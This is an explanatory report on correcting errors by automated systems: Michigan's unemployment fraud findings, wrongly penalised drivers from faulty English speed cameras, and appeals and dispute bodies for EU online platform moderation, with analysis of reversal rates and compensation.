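In its agreement with Michigan, FAST promised to ensure that its letter templates met federal and state requirements for delivery, and said that its system "will function in compliance with the Michigan Employment Security Act". Lawson treated these commitments as evidence that FAST had accepted some responsibility for the system's legality, which helped the people the state had accused. A cautious vendor might respond by refusing to make such promises, which would leave the agency to check legal compliance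 by itself.

### Reforms and later problems

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Three months later, the Department of Labor concluded that the agency's practices had violated federal law in six ways. Government Technology reports that the agency continued to use MiDAS but required a person to verify fraud findings.

In 2017 the state also changed the law. Michigan Legislature's *Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) Revisions* (2017) describes a package that cut the penalty for a first fraud to the amount obtained and for a repeat offence to one and a half times that amount. The fourfold penalty now applies only to identity thieves. A person accused over $1,000 would therefore face a first demand of $2,000 instead of $5,000. The agency must also:

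- check other government records for a current address
- reconsider a late challenge if it sent the decision to the wrong address
- refund interest it charged on overpayments caused by its own errors

People have up to three years to ask Michigan's unemployment agency to reopen a fraud case, and those accused of fraud can get help from a state advocacy programme if funds allow. Penalty money no longer goes straight into the contingency fund. The lower penalties and longer deadline probably matter most, since they reduce the damage when a letter doesn't arrive.

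During the pandemic the agency made mistakes both in paying claims and in withholding payment. Auditors identified more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. They also found that as of December 2022 the agency had made no payments in nearly 80 per cent of about 800,000 open fraud investigations, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, so any honest claimants in those cases were still waiting for their money.

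A later class action alleged that the agency also collected supposed overpayments while people's appeals were pending. The agency agreed to pay $55 million without admitting wrongdoing. FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment agency will pay $55M to workers under class-action settlement* says the deal covers people from whom the agency took money between March 2020 and April 2024. Their shares depend on how much the agency improperly collected, and they can receive more for documented harm such as eviction or bankruptcy, according to Top Class Actions. The agency had seized Bauserman's tax refund in the same way, after he protested and before anyone ruled on his case.

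## Wrong speeding penalties on English motorways

On some English motorways and major A-roads, the speed limit changes with traffic, and electronic signs show the current limit. Cameras record anyone who exceeds it. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs these roads, began upgrading some of the cameras in 2019, and the upgraded cameras occasionally applied the wrong limit. The company has counted about 2,650 of these errors since 2021. It found them in its own data, so the drivers did not have to come forward. Police also dropped tens of thousands of other cases, most of which were probably sound.

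### How the cameras got the limit wrong

The cameras followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. A camera and the signs near it must change to a new limit at the same time. National Highways attributes the anomaly to "a slight delay" between the two in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025). Suppose the limit rises from 40 to 50 mph and a driver speeds up to 48. If the camera is still using the old limit, it records her as speeding when she is driving legally.

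A delay can also cause errors when the limit falls. The law firm Irwin Mitchell explains in *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* that the cameras are supposed to allow a 10-second grace period after a change. A car travelling at 60 mph covers about 270 metres in that time. If the camera and the sign are out of step, a driver who is slowing down normally may get less than 10 seconds.

In either case the camera could measure the car's speed correctly and still record an offence that had not happened. National Highways sends the evidence to the local police force, which examines it and decides whether to issue a penalty. But an officer checking a record of 48 mph in a 40 mph limit would probably find nothing wrong with it, much as Michigan's investigators repeated the computer's mistakes.

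The affected cameras recorded about 6 million activations over the same period, of which about one in 2,260 was wrong. The 154 cameras averaged about 17 errors each over more than four years. Errors this rare are hard to notice from the totals. Fewer than 2,650 people were wrongly penalised, because police do not act on every activation. However, the count may leave out earlier errors, because it starts in 2021 and ministers told the company to check back to 2019.

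### How one driver's challenge exposed the fault

After a driver contested a speeding offence on the M5, a motorway in the west of England, National Highways looked for the same problem at other sites. Most of the dates below come from Lightwood's *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* (2025), a transport minister's statement to Parliament. The January date comes from a later government review by Tracey Westall, quoted in Ames's *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (2026).

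| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | National Highways first heard of an issue |
| 10 September 2025 | It told the Department for Transport about the fault on the M5 |
| 13 October 2025 | It told ministers that the fault was national |
| 17 October 2025 | It told its camera supplier to stop sending variable-speed data to the police |
| 15 December 2025 | It told the public |

Unsurprisingly, few drivers had uncovered the problem themselves. Someone accused of speeding can usually pay a fixed penalty or take a speed awareness course, a short class that spares them penalty points. Contesting the charge means going to court and risking a larger fine, so even a driver who is sure she was within the limit has good reason to take the course.

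At the average rate of just under two errors a day, the company's slow response would have allowed roughly 500 more wrong camera activations between January and 17 October.

Stopping the data prevented new errors, but the drivers already penalised heard nothing for another two months. Lightwood said the government had waited for an approved solution because an earlier announcement might have undermined confidence in enforcement and changed how people drove. That concern is reasonable for most drivers, but it is a weaker reason for not contacting anyone serving a wrongful driving ban.

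### Cancelling every doubtful case

National Highways gave the police a list of the camera activations it had identified as wrong. The police would contact the drivers, refund their fines and remove their points, starting with the most serious cases. The government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, told drivers to take no action. This arrangement protects people who would never have suspected an error, though it depends on the list being complete.

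The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK, told all the affected forces to cancel cases in progress, including those the fault had not affected. Lightwood said this meant cancelling tens of thousands of speed awareness courses and dropping thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. Visavadia (2026), in *Labour moves to correct a major speed camera error*, puts the number of courses at more than 36,000, about 14 times the number of known errors.

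Lightwood did not explain the police chiefs' decision, but it likely had several reasons. Prosecutors must prove speeding beyond reasonable doubt, and a known fault would give every defendant an argument, including those who had been speeding. Prosecutors also generally have only six months from the offence to start a case, so many cases from the summer of 2025 would have expired while the company was still investigating. And police had little reason to rely on the company's list, since the company had only recently discovered that a problem on the M5 was national.

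Cancelling everything also cancelled a large number of lawful penalties. If the 36,000 course cases had the same error rate as activations in general, only about 16 of them were wrong. Errors may have been more common among cases that reached this stage, but even if the true number was ten times higher, at 160, the cancellation would have let off 35,840 drivers who had broken the limit.

If police had instead checked each case against the company's data and caught 90 per cent of the errors, they would have wrongly sent 16 people on a course. Cancelling every case spared those 16, but it also dropped 2,240 lawful cases for each of them. At an assumed fee of £90, the lost courses would have been worth about £3.2 million. Cancelling every case looks hard to justify when the penalty is a short class, but easier to justify when the driver could lose her licence, so police could have cancelled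 the prosecutions and checked the course cases individually.

The calculation assumes, however, that the company understood what was wrong with its cameras. In November 2026 ministers announced that testing had found a possible second fault, dating from the same upgrade. A check designed to find the first fault might have missed the second. The police chiefs could not have known this in 2025, but their caution now looks more sensible than the published error rate suggests.

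Broad cancellation also treated similar drivers differently, because the instruction applied mainly to unfinished cases. A driver who had in fact been speeding and took her course promptly would presumably get nothing back, while another who put it off escaped the penalty.

The longer suspension of the cameras probably reduced enforcement far more than the cancelled cases did. In December 2025 National Highways announced that it was implementing a fix. In October 2026 Justin Madders, the roads minister, told Parliament that the fix was still "undergoing thorough testing", according to Ames's *Speed camera go-slow continues* (2026). The cameras cover 440 miles of road and had been recording about 1.5 million activations a year, though many would not have led to a penalty. Police continued to use patrols, mobile cameras and average-speed cameras, and National Highways paid for extra traffic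 patrols.

### Losses beyond the fine and the points

A standard speeding penalty is £100 and three points on the driver's licence. For someone who paid the fine and suffered no other loss, a refund and the removal of the points are close to a full remedy. Even three years' simple interest at 5 per cent would add only £15. Some drivers lost much more:

- Insurers often charge more for drivers with points. An extra £60 a year for four years would come to £240, more than twice the fine.
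- Courts normally ban drivers who collect 12 points within three years, so three wrongful points could cost someone with nine her licence. New drivers can lose theirs at six.
- A delivery driver who loses her licence may lose her job too, and removing the points later will not get it back.
- A driver who went to court may have a conviction, which the police cannot erase themselves.

Lightwood promised "steps" to correct wrongful prosecutions. Visavadia's article suggests that very few drivers were wrongly banned, so compensating them properly should be affordable.

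The government has promised to consider further losses but does not appear to have set up a formal compensation scheme with published amounts or deadlines. Lord Hendy, another transport minister, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that drivers whom the police contact also receive details of how to approach National Highways with evidence of costs, such as those of losing a licence (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 21st January 2026*). Sky News' *Thousands more speeding cases could be overturned due to faulty cameras* (2026) reports that he suggested higher insurance premiums might also qualify.

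Members of Parliament pressed for more specific commitments. One asked whether the government had set money aside for lost interest and higher premiums. Lightwood replied that National Highways would consider claims "on a case by case basis", according to Parallel Parliament's *Speed Limits* (2026). He gave much the same answer the next day when asked whether ministers would contact insurers on drivers' behalf. It appears that drivers must ask for a new premium themselves.

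This process has two weaknesses. National Highways judges claims about its own mistake, and a driver it refuses may have little recourse because English law limits damages against public bodies. The burden of proof may also discourage small claims, as it probably did for the parents whose Child Benefit HMRC suspended. A modest lump-sum payment would avoid that problem for drivers whose insurance premiums rose, but not for those who lost a job.

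### The Westall review and the end of the cameras

The government published Westall's review on 17 November 2026. Westall is a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, which owns National Highways, so the review was independent of the company but not of the government. The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) sets out the review's terms, which ruled out determining liability or blaming individuals. The review could therefore explain the failure but not decide who owed drivers compensation.

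Westall identified ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem between when it was first reported and when it was publicly announced. In the passages Ames quotes, she criticises National Highways for making too little use of data, misjudging the cause and scale of the fault, and failing to listen to people. She also found that it had not followed its own crisis procedures and that senior leaders had been slow to take charge. Nick Harris, the chief executive, announced his resignation in January 2026, about two weeks after the review began, but Ames does not establish that the cameras were the reason.

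These findings make the M5 driver's challenge look less like a lucky exception. The company already had a warning and the records it needed to investigate, and it could have limited the damage months earlier by checking whether the problem existed elsewhere.

On the day the review came out, Madders told Parliament about the possible second fault, which concerned how the cameras "may activate in specific circumstances". He also announced that the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, was revoking its approval of the camera model, the HADECS3X. The Home Office appears to have done this because of the possible second fault, since it had already approved a solution to the first.

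The Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* traces the approval requirement to a 1988 statute that made radar readings admissible in speeding prosecutions only if a minister had approved the type of device. *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026) notes that without approval, all 154 cameras are in effect useless for catching speeding drivers. Revoking approval does not automatically cancel older penalties, but it may encourage more drivers to challenge them.

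National Highways is ending its contract with the vendor, Verra Mobility, for using the cameras in enforcement. Madders said National Highways had bought the system on the basis that it would keep its approval, and was considering its commercial and legal options. That condition resembles the promises about legal compliance in Michigan's contract with FAST, and it may help National Highways recover some of the costs that taxpayers would otherwise bear.

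### Camera errors in other countries

Ireland, South Australia and Colorado Springs also had to correct speeding penalties in 2026, but for different kinds of error. In Ireland, faults in two fixed cameras invalidated more than 2,700 offences, and drivers had penalty points removed, Cunningham (2026) reports in *C&AG*. This was about 1,350 offences per camera, compared with 17 errors per camera in England. South Australian police withdrew 8,000 fines worth A$4.7 million, or about A$590 each, because of a mistake in how they tested mobile cameras, according to Cedar News' *SA Police forced to tear-up more than 8000 Speeding Fines* (2026). Many of those drivers may have been speeding, so the police there, too, may have cancelled deserved penalties. In Colorado Springs, police found more than 2,000 incorrect citations after Verra Mobility changed its location codes in a software update. Blyn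 (2026), in *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software update*, describes the drivers as speeders who were charged twice. If that was the only error, the city could correct it by refunding the extra charge and keeping the original penalty.

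## Appeals inside online platforms in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, lets people challenge an online platform's decision to remove their post, reduce its visibility or close their account. The first step is a free complaint to the platform. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have contested 165 million decisions this way, and platforms have reversed 30 per cent of them. This figure is a poor guide to how often platforms make mistakes, and users who win rarely receive any money, though the Commission, the EU's executive body, presents the result as a success for users.

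### Reasons, complaints and human review

Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts their content for being illegal or breaking the platform's terms. The statement must disclose any use of automated means. In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99 per cent of their decisions on their own terms. Most disputes are therefore about rules written by the same company that decides the complaint.

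Article 20 gives the user six months to complain. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. If the complaint shows that the content broke neither the law nor the terms, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay". The platform must also explain its answer and tell the user about other ways to seek redress. Article 20, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires qualified staff to supervise these decisions and bars platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means".

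Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording leaves room for staff to supervise the system at a higher level. Software could then propose an answer to every complaint while people monitored the overall results. Many users would instead take the wording to mean that a person reads every complaint.

Following the stricter reading would be expensive but possible. TikTok received about 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, or 84,000 a day. If each took two minutes, about 350 people working eight-hour shifts could handle each day's complaints. According to Social Media Today, TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in its latest report, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Difficult cases would take longer than two minutes, but many complaints about a single comment or video would not.

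### What the platforms report

Large platforms publish reports every six months, and since the second half of 2025 they have had to use a common EU format. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the complaint figures for that period. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the platforms' own estimates of precision, the share of removals that were correct.

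| Platform | Complaints | Share reversed | Reported precision of automated moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% | 97.6% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | 36% | 96% and 97% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% | 86%, excluding advertisements |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 12% | 94% |

Across all the large services that disclosed outcomes, including online shops, the reversal rate was 39 per cent. The fashion retailer SHEIN reversed 94 per cent of its decisions. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but not how many succeeded.

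These figures do not separate complaints about automated decisions from complaints about human ones. Automation is common: TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without human review. The Commission runs a public database of statements of reasons, but its labels for automation are unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million entries from eight social media platforms. Facebook and Instagram had not marked any decisions as fully automated, although their own reports described extensive automation. X had marked nearly all its decisions as manual, although it made them almost instantly. The entries cannot be linked to particular posts or users, so outside researchers cannot match an automated removal with its appeal.

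Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) is more detailed. It covers the EU from January to June 2025 and gives both the automated share of removals and the outcome of complaints for each type of violation:

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Automated share | Complaints | Restorations as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 6.8 million | 99.6% | 289,000 | 22% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 1.7 million | 92% | 364,000 | 59% |
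| Hateful conduct | 1.4 million | 89% | 217,000 | 16% |
| Restricted goods and services | 269,000 | 35% | 55,000 | 48% |
| All removals, including other reasons | 14.3 million | 86% | 1.5 million | 37% |

The share of removals made by software does not by itself explain how often decisions are reversed. Software made about nine in ten of the removals for both nudity and hateful conduct, yet complaints against nudity removals succeeded nearly four times as often as those against hateful conduct removals. People probably find it easier to agree that a photograph contains no nudity than that a joke is not hateful.

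Meta also published an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automatically moderated items that it later restored, though it acknowledges that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". The rate was 4.1 per cent for Facebook and Instagram together. On Instagram it varied by language, from 6.1 per cent in Spanish to 22.1 per cent in Danish, for which Meta had only 23 reviewers across the two platforms. The software may have been worse at Danish, but Danish speakers may also have appealed more often.

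### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

By the companies' own figures, about 14 per cent of YouTube's automated removals are wrong, compared with 2.4 per cent of TikTok's. Yet TikTok reverses nearly five times as large a share of the decisions that users challenge. Its higher reversal rate therefore does not show that TikTok is less accurate than YouTube. The companies may calculate precision differently, so the error figures do not prove that YouTube is less accurate either.

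Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly, an error rate of 5 per cent. Of the 50 people wronged, 40 appeal, and 60 people whose posts deserved removal also appeal. If the reviewer decides every appeal correctly, the platform reverses 40 of the 100 appealed decisions, so its reversal rate is 40 per cent, eight times its error rate.

Other combinations of errors, appeals and reviewing produce exactly the same result. In every row below, the platform removes 1,000 posts, receives 100 appeals and reverses 40 decisions:

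| Wrong removals | Appeals against wrong removals | Appeals against correct removals | What the reviewer does | Wrong removals never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 20 | 80 | Reverses all 20 errors and 20 correct removals | 0 |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 60 | Decides every appeal correctly | 10 |
| 200 (20%) | 80 | 20 | Reverses 40 errors and misses the other 40 | 160 |
| 300 (30%) | 40 | 60 | Decides every appeal correctly | 260 |

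The error rate in the last row is 15 times the rate in the first, but a report that gave only appeals and reversals would look the same for both rows.

How often users appeal varies with the reason for removal. On Instagram, complaints amounted to 4 per cent of spam removals but 21 per cent of removals for nudity. The DSA lets platforms suspend users who repeatedly make obviously unfounded complaints, and Maynard reports that YouTube did this about 1.5 million times in the second half of 2025. Suspensions may deter people who abuse the system, but they could also discourage honest users who are unsure of the rules.

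Reversals are more useful as a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, start from the observation that every justified reversal is one confirmed error. If *e* is the share of reversals that the platform should not have granted, then:

number of errors ≥ (1 − *e*) × number of reversals

This holds whoever chooses to appeal, because errors that nobody challenges can only add to the total. Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3 per cent of its removals will be wrong, but it reverses 4.7 per cent of them (47,000 out of a million). It has missed its target unless more than 36 per cent of those reversals were undeserved. In the first row of the table, half the reversals were undeserved, so the minimum is 20 errors, which is also the true number. In the last row, the minimum is 40 and the true number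 is 300, so although the method can show that a platform is doing badly, a low minimum does not show that it is doing well.

Instagram's 559,393 restorations equal 3.9 per cent of the items it removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 90 per cent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram were correct worldwide, and concludes that about one removal in ten was a mistake. If that rate had applied to Instagram in the EU earlier in the year, about 1.4 million removals would have been wrong, and complaints would have corrected at most 39 per cent of them. The comparison is rough because the periods and regions differ and some restorations concern older removals, but it suggests that most people whose posts Instagram wrongly removed did not get them back by complaining.

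### What a falling rate can mean

The platform in the earlier example made 50 wrong removals, and 40 of the 100 appeals it received succeeded. If it improves its software and makes only 25 errors the next year, and 20 of those users appeal along with the same 60 whose posts deserved removal, the reversal rate falls from 40 per cent to 25 per cent (20 out of 80).

Suppose instead that the software doesn't improve, but the notices become so vague that half of the wronged users who would have appealed give up. The platform again receives 80 appeals and reverses 20. Its published figures match those of the platform that halved its errors, but it has made as many mistakes as before and corrected fewer of them.

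Reviewers could also lower the rate by rejecting more valid appeals. Agarwal and colleagues point out that granting fewer appeals makes the numbers look better "without correcting a single wrongful removal".

A rise in the reversal rate can also have several explanations. In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million content removals by TikTok and Meta and won 35 per cent of the time, according to PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. A year later, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram together received about 31 million complaints and reversed their decisions in 41 per cent of cases. The platforms may have made more mistakes or reviewed complaints more generously, or more wronged users may have learned that they could appeal. The later figures may also include types of decision that the earlier ones left out.

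A random audit would settle most of this. Reviewers would take a random sample of removals, including those nobody had appealed against, and decide each case again without knowing the earlier outcome. In a sample of 2,000, they would expect to find about 50 errors if the error rate had fallen to 2.5 per cent, and about 100 if it was still 5 per cent. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. At two minutes a case, the audit would take about 67 hours.

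A platform would need separate samples by language and by rule, because one overall sample would not reveal whether it was failing Danish speakers or mishandling one particular rule. The auditors might also share the company's misunderstanding of its own policy, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. An outside body would reduce that risk by rechecking part of the sample.

The DSA already requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy, and the new format requires precision and an explanation of the method. But it does not define how platforms must measure accuracy, so a company can base its figure on complaints. Meta did this with its automation overturn rate, and rejecting more appeals would have improved it. The law also does not require platforms to commit to a target in advance. Agarwal and colleagues propose such a target, but admit that companies would be tempted to set it low.

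### Meta's account suspensions

Losing an account is usually worse than losing a post, because the user's contacts, photographs and customers may go with it. In the first half of 2025, Instagram closed 43.7 million accounts in the EU, 92 per cent of them automatically. Users made 11.9 million complaints, and Instagram restored 4.6 million accounts, most of which it had closed under the heading "account integrity". For fraud and deception, it closed 170,708 accounts, received 89,259 complaints and restored 44,864 accounts, about a quarter of those it had closed. Some of those users may have won by supplying new evidence, such as proof of identity, so not every restoration shows that the original decision was careless.

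Meta has since reported in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025. In March 2026 it announced that AI would play a larger part in judging accounts and handling appeals. It later laid off thousands of staff, including some who did that work. Shopifreaks (2026) reports that Meta's moderation workforce for the EU fell from about 7,700 to 5,900.

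That same month, Meta flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson for deletion, accusing her of fraud and deception. She and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes her case and that of Athenia Rodney, whose group JuneteenthNY lost its accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened.

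More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames the new AI for those bans, but it doesn't explain why Hanson's appeal failed or why Rodney needed a journalist's help. Even if the 13 per cent figure is right, where human staff would get 10 per cent of decisions wrong, the new tools would still get 8.7 per cent wrong.

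In Germany, users described appeals that barely worked. Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment rental project in May 2026 because Meta had suspended the Facebook account linked to them. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta's email gave no specific reason. When Soza Martínez followed the link to appeal, he saw a message that Meta was already checking his documents, although he had not submitted any.

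PRAZZLE Arts, a platform for artists run from Hamburg, also lost its Instagram page. Its founder, Ann Austin, said that the work of thousands of people had disappeared and that some festivals had stopped replying to her. She paid for Meta's subscription service just to reach a human, but spoke to one only once, and that person could not help. After a few months, Meta permanently disabled the account. Article 12 of the DSA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, already requires platforms to offer users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools.

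Meta told Ströbele Romero that it gives reasons as the DSA requires, but did not answer when asked whether a human always oversees appeals. The evidence in these cases comes largely from the users and does not prove that the suspensions were wrong. If the users' descriptions are accurate, Meta failed to give them the explanation and the working complaint process that the law requires even for people who have broken the rules.

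Outside the EU, users cannot rely on these rights. Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto, lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), she was told within minutes of appealing that her case was closed and she could not appeal again. Meta said only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, has also raised "due process concerns" about how the company bans accounts, according to Bell's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (2026).

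### Reinstatement without money

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to reverse a wrong decision but does not require it to pay for the consequences. If a business that earns €4,000 a month through Instagram wrongly loses its account for six weeks, it misses about €5,500 in income. A successful complaint restores the account and its followers, but the business would need a separate claim for damages to recover the income. The independent bodies that review platforms' decisions also mainly decide whether to restore content or accounts.

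The same gap affects people who earn money directly from their posts. In the first half of 2025, Instagram received 1,505 complaints about restrictions on earning money from particular content and lifted 999 restrictions. Its report does not mention any payments for income lost while the restrictions were in place.

For most users, the value of winning an appeal depends on how quickly they win. Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint, and someone who gets an account back that fast has probably lost very little. A business that wins after six months may have lost most of its customers, but Article 20 gives it no additional remedy.

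## Independent dispute bodies and court damages for platform users

A user who loses an internal complaint, or wins it too late, can take the dispute outside the platform. Article 21 of the DSA lets people in the EU ask an independent body to review the decision, usually for free. They can also sue. The independent bodies are fairly quick, but they can't force a platform to restore an account and don't award damages for lost income. Courts can do both, though a lawsuit often costs more than the account was worth.

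### How an outside appeal works

An out-of-court dispute body needs a certificate, valid for up to five years, from the regulator in its home country. The body must be independent of platforms and users, know the relevant rules and work quickly. Its members' pay must not depend on who wins. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine such bodies. A certificate is valid throughout the EU, so a user in Lithuania can choose a body in Ireland if it handles the platform and language they need.

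Users can take the same kinds of dispute to an independent dispute body as to the platform's own complaint system, including disputes about posts the platform left up. They don't have to use the platform's system first, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, and they can still go to court at any stage.

The body's decision is not binding. Article 21, as Prighter reproduces it, requires both sides to "engage, in good faith" with the body, but does not define this. A platform may refuse to engage if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved. Otherwise it presumably has to supply what the body needs and seriously consider the result, though it may still disagree. The largest platforms have a further reason to carry out these decisions, because the DSA lists doing so as one way to reduce the risks their services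 create.

In December 2025 a Czech photographer asked Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, to review Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules required. The centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

### The platform pays, whoever wins

If the user wins, the platform must pay all the body's fees and refund the user's reasonable expenses for the dispute. These expenses do not include income lost while an account was closed. If the platform wins, it can't recover its costs from the user unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. The body may charge the user a nominal fee, and its charges to the platform must not exceed its own costs.

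Dispute bodies' published fees vary widely. In spring 2025, Appeals Centre Europe charged platforms €95 a case and planned to charge users €5 if they lost, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*. The Austrian body, RTR, charges platforms more the longer they take to answer (RTR, 2026). The Italian body, ADR Center, bases its fees mainly on how much work a case needs (*Service Fees*).

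| Body | Fee to the platform, before tax | What changes the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe | €95 | Nothing reported |
| RTR | €51.69 to €465.21 | The lowest fee applies to a full answer within 14 days and the highest after 45 days; late or empty answers can each add €310.14 |
| ADR Center | €250 to €1,500 | €250 if the platform backs down or settles before the decision, €500 for a standard decision, more for a complex one |

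Unlike a flat fee, the Austrian and Italian fees reward platforms for answering quickly or correcting a mistake early. With a flat fee of €95, a platform that ignores a case saves staff time and pays the same as one that finds the content, submits it and argues its side.

The fees are also small relative to the number of decisions. Appeals Centre Europe received 4,955 eligible disputes about Instagram in the year to March 2026, which would cost Meta about €471,000 at €95 each. Spread over the 43.7 million accounts that Instagram closed in the EU in the first half of 2025 alone, that year's fees come to about one cent per account. Other bodies also charge Meta, but the total would have to be many times larger to pay for even a brief human check of every closure. Laboratory experiments have tested whether a fee rule like this makes platforms more careful.

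### One set of decisions, several headlines

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions. After examining the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. The other 7,378 were default decisions, in which the centre ruled for the user because the platform had not supplied the content.

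The success rate depends on which of these cases one counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All rulings for the user, including default decisions | 9,092 of 10,285 decisions | 88% |
| Rulings for the user after review | 1,714 of 2,907 reviewed cases | 59% |
| Rulings for the user after review, as a share of all decisions | 1,714 of 10,285 decisions | 17% |
| The same rulings, as a share of eligible disputes | 1,714 of about 12,400 disputes | 14% |

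The first figure measures how often users formally won, and the second measures how often the centre disagreed with a platform when it could see the evidence. The last two show how few people won a ruling based on the evidence. The centre now emphasises the 59 per cent, but when its first report came out, *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* (Jahangir, 2025) led with the finding that the centre had overturned more than three-quarters of 1,500 decisions, a figure that included the defaults.

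Even the 59 per cent figure combines different kinds of complaint. Most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted the platform to remove someone else's post, and the centre ruled for them 63 per cent of the time. It overturned 52 per cent of the post removals it reviewed and 35 per cent of the account suspensions. Its figures for each platform add up to 723 reviewed cases in which users challenged a removal or suspension, and it sided with the user in 351 of them, or 49 per cent.

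Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or promote media diversity brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, over a third of the total. They looked for posts that broke the rules and won 68 per cent of their disputes. This is a sensible way to find violations that a platform misses, but it makes the overall success rate a poor guide to how often platforms make mistakes. The platforms' own reversal rates have the same weakness.

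### Suspended accounts and default decisions

The centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they quickly became its largest category. By March 2026 it had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind and had reviewed the content in fewer than 150 of them.

To judge a suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may make a default decision. Sometimes a platform says it can't find the post, even when the user has supplied the details the platform agreed were enough to identify it. Sometimes it sends only the short description on the user's profile. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram, or about 2 per cent.

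Platforms may have difficulty showing why they banned an account, because it can break the rules through a pattern of behaviour, such as sending thousands of similar messages, that its last post may not reveal. But a platform could explain that pattern and send the dispute body evidence of it. If it sends nothing, the body cannot tell a justified ban from a mistake.

The reviewed cases are too few and too unusual for the 35 per cent figure to show that about two-thirds of account suspensions are correct. A platform might find it easier to send content when the violation is obvious, which would make its suspensions look more accurate than they are. The thousands of default decisions do not show that the other suspensions were wrong either, because the centre never saw the evidence.

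In a default decision, the dispute body rules in the user's favour but can't say that the user followed the rules, so the platform has little reason to change its decision. The centre says it hears from frustrated users every week. Hughes (2026), the centre's chief executive, says in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are discussing common standards that might solve the problem.

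The centre took an average of 65 days to issue a decision. A business that earns €4,000 a month through Instagram would lose about €8,500 in that time, even if Meta restored its account on the day of the ruling.

### Do platforms follow the decisions?

Appeals Centre Europe does not consistently find out whether platforms carry out its rulings. It made more than 1,000 rulings on the three organisations' disputes but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. In other cases, platforms had rejected the decision or not replied.

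User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, routinely asks platforms for this information. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports its results for 2025. Platforms ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9 per cent of all cases, with rates of about 90 per cent at TikTok and 13 per cent at Meta. User Rights staff co-wrote the article with staff of Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice. Both organisations have an interest in platforms taking the system seriously, and the figures come from User Rights' own records.

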